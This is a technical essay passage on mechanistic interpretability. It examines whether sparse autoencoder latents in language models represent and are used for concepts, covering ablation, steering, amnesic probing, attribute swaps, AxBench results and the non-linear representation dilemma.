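Yetman gives four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Harding does not present her criteria as necessary and sufficient, and both accounts require evidence about causes, so the two are closer than the objections suggest.

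The misrepresentation test is useful for SAE latents even if it does not belong in a definition. Suppose a latent fires on French and also on Portuguese texts with many accents. It might represent French, in which case it misrepresents the Portuguese texts, or it might correctly represent accents. Probe accuracy cannot settle which it represents. If turning the latent off on the Portuguese texts improves the model's continuations, the later layers probably use it as a sign of French.

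### Editing a single latent

The simplest test of use is to change one latent and see what happens to the output. If an experimenter sets latent $i$ to a value $c$ and leaves the rest of the activation alone, the activation becomes

$$x'=x+(c-f_i(x))\,d_i$$

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) use this procedure, from Templeton and colleagues, in *Steering LLMs?*. They compute the SAE's reconstruction error before the edit and add it back afterward, so the error stays the same. Some experimenters pass on the edited reconstruction without the error. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the measured effect then includes both the edit's effect and damage from imperfect reconstruction.

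Ablation sets $c$ to zero. If the answer changes, it depended on what the latent contributed on this text. On texts where the latent does not fire, ablation changes nothing. For example, ablating the main latent for words starting with S has no effect on "short", because another latent has absorbed the letter, but the model may still use the letter.

A network can also have redundant latents. Suppose two latents each add 1 along the French direction, and the next layer responds if the total exceeds 0.5. Ablating either one leaves a total of 1, so the output does not change, but ablating both changes it. If ablating a latent has no effect, that is therefore weak evidence that the network does not use it.

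Steering sets $c$ to a high value or adds a multiple of $d_i$ to the activation. If the model then writes about the concept, the direction can influence the output, but the model may not normally use it that way. Jørgensen and Hansen tried values from 100 to 575 and chose the best one for each latent. The chosen values may be far from those the latent has on ordinary text.

### Removing a concept's linear trace

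Ablating one latent leaves behind whatever other latents carry about the concept. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in a 2021 paper, aims to remove everything about it that a linear probe could use. The experimenter fits a probe with weights $w$ and deletes the component of every activation along $w$:

$$x'=x-\frac{w\cdot x}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

The experimenter then fits a new probe to the edited activations and repeats the procedure until no linear probe can detect the concept. If the model performs worse with the edited activations, it presumably used the concept. Deleting directions can hurt performance regardless of what they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions and compared the results.

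Such an edit can also change other concepts. In the earlier example, the concept vectors are $(1,0)$ for "cat" and $(0.6,0.8)$ for "happy", and the cat probe is $(1,-0.75)$. A text that is about a cat but not about happiness has the activation $(1,0)$. Deleting the component along the cat probe gives $(0.36,0.48)$, which is 0.6 times the "happy" vector. This lowers the cat reading to 0 but raises the happy reading from 0 to 0.6. If cats and happiness are independent, a second probe can still weakly detect cats from this false happy signal, and removing the signal also deletes happiness. A change in the model's output could then be due to either concept.

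Harding discusses this problem and also notes that a nonlinear probe can still detect the property after the procedure has removed every linear trace, so later layers might detect it too. The method can therefore suggest that the model uses a concept when the harm comes from removing a different one, and it can miss a concept that the model uses nonlinearly.

### Swapping one attribute

RAVEL, a benchmark that Huang and colleagues published in 2024, provides the causal editing test that Korznikov and colleagues used, in which Paris should move to Japan but keep French as its language. An experimenter runs the model on a text about Paris and a text about Tokyo, chooses a set $F$ of latents for the country, and copies only their values from one text to the other. If the reconstruction error stays the same, the edited activation is

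$$x'=x_{\text{Paris}}+\sum_{i\in F}\left(f_i(x_{\text{Tokyo}})-f_i(x_{\text{Paris}})\right)d_i$$

The swap has two advantages over steering. It sets each latent to a value it has on a real text, although the combination of values may still be unnatural. The test also checks that other attributes stay the same, as Harding's test for use requires. But success does not show that the SAE found the right directions, because SAEs with partly random dictionaries scored about as well as trained ones.

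A swap can even succeed through a route that the network does not normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues. To illustrate it, suppose that an activation has two entries. The first is 1 on French texts and 0 on others, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on every real text, but changing it would change the output. The network detects French in some other way.

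An experimenter could also copy the reading along the diagonal direction $(0.71,0.71)$ from a French text, $(1,0)$, to an English one, $(0,0)$. This raises the English text's reading from 0 to 0.71 by adding $(0.5,0.5)$ to its activation. The output changes because the second entry is no longer 0. The experimenter has moved a real signal about French into a channel that real texts never activate, and might wrongly conclude that the network uses the diagonal direction to detect French.

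### Measuring directions and intervening directions

Park and colleagues, in work on the linear representation hypothesis, distinguish the direction that measures a concept from the direction that changes it. The cat and happy vectors show why the two can differ. If later layers read the strengths of both concepts correctly, adding the concept vector for "cat" to an activation has a different effect from adding the probe vector for "cat".

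| Vector added | Change in cat reading | Change in happy reading |
|---|---|---|
| Concept vector, (1, 0) | +1 | 0 |
| Probe vector, (1, −0.75) | +1.56 | −0.94 |

The probe vector's second entry is negative, which keeps happiness out of the cat reading. When the experimenter adds this vector to an activation, the same entry also makes the text less happy. Jørgensen and Hansen apply the same reasoning to SAEs. The encoder weights detect a concept and may also reflect other signals, so the dictionary direction is the more natural choice for steering.

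*AxBench* tests both abilities on the same concepts. To measure steering, Wu and colleagues gave the model ten everyday instructions per concept and added a multiple of each method's vector to the model's activations while it answered. They used half of the instructions to choose the multiple from 14 options and the other half for scoring. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0. The table gives averages over the four layers.

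| Method | Detection, AUC | Steering, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, one vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen by its detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe and the difference between class averages detect concepts about equally well, but steering with the difference works more than twice as well as steering with the probe. We would expect this from the cat example. If texts with and without cats are equally happy on average, happiness cancels out of the difference, which then points along the concept vector.

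The two SAE rows are the most relevant to latents. The concepts came from another language model's descriptions of the SAE's latents. The described latent detected its concept with an AUC of only 0.695. When Wu and colleagues instead chose the latent that best detected the concept in the training texts, readability improved to an AUC of 0.917, but steering became slightly worse. They acknowledge that poor descriptions are partly to blame for the SAEs' results.

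Detection and steering do not have to conflict. ReFT-r1 trains one vector for both, and it does both fairly well. Steering scores also depend on more than a vector's direction. A vector trained only for steering had the lowest score, 0.026, but Wu and colleagues note that it was hard to use when they fixed its length, so scaling may be part of the problem.

### Latents for inputs and latents for outputs

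Arad and colleagues (2025) distinguish latents that respond to a concept in the input from latents that affect the output. A latent that fires on French text might help later layers process a sentence's meaning without making the model write in French. Another latent might make French words more likely in the output while firing on few texts that a person would label French. A description based only on the texts where a latent fires would suit the first latent but could miss the second's effect on the output.

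Jørgensen and Hansen used this distinction to revisit the results of *AxBench*. They matched latents in Gemma 2 9B to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, predicting a tag when a latent fired on more than a certain share of a post's tokens. They scored each match with a version of F1 that treats every tag as if it applied to one post in a thousand. For a tag on 1% of posts, a false positive therefore counts about ten times as much as in ordinary F1. They kept only latents with a high "output score", Arad and colleagues' proxy for steering ability, and then took the 50 best pairs of latent and tag.

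They report that these latents steer almost as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that averaged 0.615 in *AxBench*, but less well than prompting. However, their method chooses concepts for which the SAE has a good latent, while Wu and colleagues fixed the concepts in advance. The result shows that some latents steer well, but not that an SAE has such a latent for any given concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen also describe choosing a separate strength for each latent as an improvement, saying that Wu and colleagues used one strength for all. But *AxBench* reports that Wu and colleagues chose the strength separately for every concept, so separate strengths probably do not explain the better scores.

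They also found that the latents that best matched a tag were "surprisingly causal" of it, even without the output score. A high score for both precision and recall may therefore be a better guide to a latent's effects than a description or an AUC. Together, the two studies suggest that readability can help find latents worth testing, but that their effects still need to be tested.

### Used but not readable

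A network could also use a concept that isn't linearly readable. In the earlier example of three concepts that share one dimension, no linear probe can detect the first, but two ReLU units in the next layer could. Amnesic probing stops when no linear probe succeeds, so it would leave this concept in place and find no effect.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show how this can affect causal tests. They trained a small three-layer network on four-part inputs to output whether two comparisons have the same result. The first comparison is whether the first part equals the second, and the other is whether the third equals the fourth. One possible algorithm computes each comparison separately and then checks whether the results match.

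To test whether a network follows this algorithm, researchers look for a variable in its activations that behaves like the result of the first comparison. Suppose the first two parts of an input are equal and the last two are not, so the correct answer is "no". If researchers replace the candidate variable's value with its value from an input whose first two parts differ, both comparisons now come out as "not equal", and the answer should change to "yes". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the answer the algorithm predicts.

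The experimenter finds the variable with an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses the activation in new coordinates. Accuracy fell sharply in the third layer with linear maps but stayed close to its maximum in every layer with nonlinear maps. The third layer may just store the comparisons in a nonlinear form, but someone who used only linear maps might conclude that it no longer contains them.

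### The non-linear representation dilemma

Allowing nonlinear maps creates a worse problem. Sutter and colleagues prove that, with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it. The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, that every layer gives different inputs different activations, and that every output is reachable from some activation in each layer. It also assumes that the network has enough room to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

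Under these conditions, the map can compute the algorithm itself. Because each activation identifies its input, a sufficiently complex map can calculate any of the algorithm's variables from the activation. After the experimenter swaps that variable's value, the inverse map can produce an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. The swap then succeeds even if nothing in the network corresponds to the variable. Hewitt and Liang use random control labels to address the same concern about complex probes.

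In practice, the maps also succeeded on networks that could not do the task, a case the theorem does not cover. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the model must name the recipient. The algorithm's variable was the order of the names. Nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start of the model's training.

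Researchers therefore risk missing concepts that the network uses nonlinearly if they allow only linear maps, but they learn nothing about the network from a successful test if they allow any map. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal tests depend on an assumption about how networks encode information and cannot replace that assumption.

The strongest reply is that the theorem guarantees only that a map exists, not that it works on inputs outside the data used to find it. In Sutter and colleagues' own experiments, the nonlinear map had low accuracy when the test sentences contained names that were absent from the training sentences. A random split did not reveal this problem, because the maps did generalise to unseen sentences with familiar names.

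Comparing a map's success with the network's own ability also helps. Linear maps followed the network's performance during training much more closely than the complex maps did. Sutter and colleagues see this as a reason to favour linear representation here, but admit that they cannot formally justify the intuition. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network, so they too may learn part of the task.

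Harding's requirement that a probe be plausible suggests a compromise in which experimenters allow nonlinear decoders, but only ones that the later layers could compute. This rule would allow the two ReLU units in the example above. The rule alone would not exclude an eight-layer map in a network with many layers left, and Harding considers the exact criterion for decoders an open problem.

The dilemma is less severe for SAEs. An alignment map is trained on the answers that the algorithm predicts, so it can learn the task itself. An SAE cannot learn the task this way because its training uses neither labels nor an algorithm. But an experimenter who searches 16,384 latents for the ones whose edits work best is also fitting the test, so new examples and random dictionaries matter here too.

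### A combined test

Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for claims about mechanisms. They count a change in behaviour without adequate controls as weak evidence and a targeted edit with the predicted effect as moderate evidence. Stronger evidence includes controls for reconstruction error and tests of alternative routes through the network. Suppose that someone claims that a model uses a certain latent to continue French texts in French. A test that combines these demands with Harding's criteria would have to do the following:

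1. Show that the latent detects French on new kinds of text, including Portuguese texts with many accents and English texts with French names, and does so better than word counts or the best latent in a random dictionary.
2. State in advance how each edit should change the output, then ablate the latent on French texts and copy its values between French and English texts, keeping the reconstruction error the same.
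3. Compare the effect with edits of equal size along random directions and along the difference between the class averages.
4. Check that probes for other concepts, such as topic and tone, give nearly the same readings after the edit, and that the model's answers about them stay the same.
5. Find texts on which the latent is wrong, correct its value, and see whether the continuation improves.
6. Identify the later components that respond to the latent, check that they also respond to it on unedited texts, and ablate likely backups together with it.
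7. Repeat the edits on texts and combinations of concepts that played no part in choosing the latent.

The fifth and sixth items are the hardest to replace with anything simpler. The fifth is needed to rule out that the latent represents accents, and the sixth to rule out that the edit works through a pathway that real texts never activate.

The experiment by Chanin and colleagues on the word "short" already includes several of these steps. Their second edit is the most informative because it removed only the S direction from the absorbing latent, which ties the effect to the letter. The effect of ablating the whole latent could have come from removing something else the latent contributes when the model processes "short".
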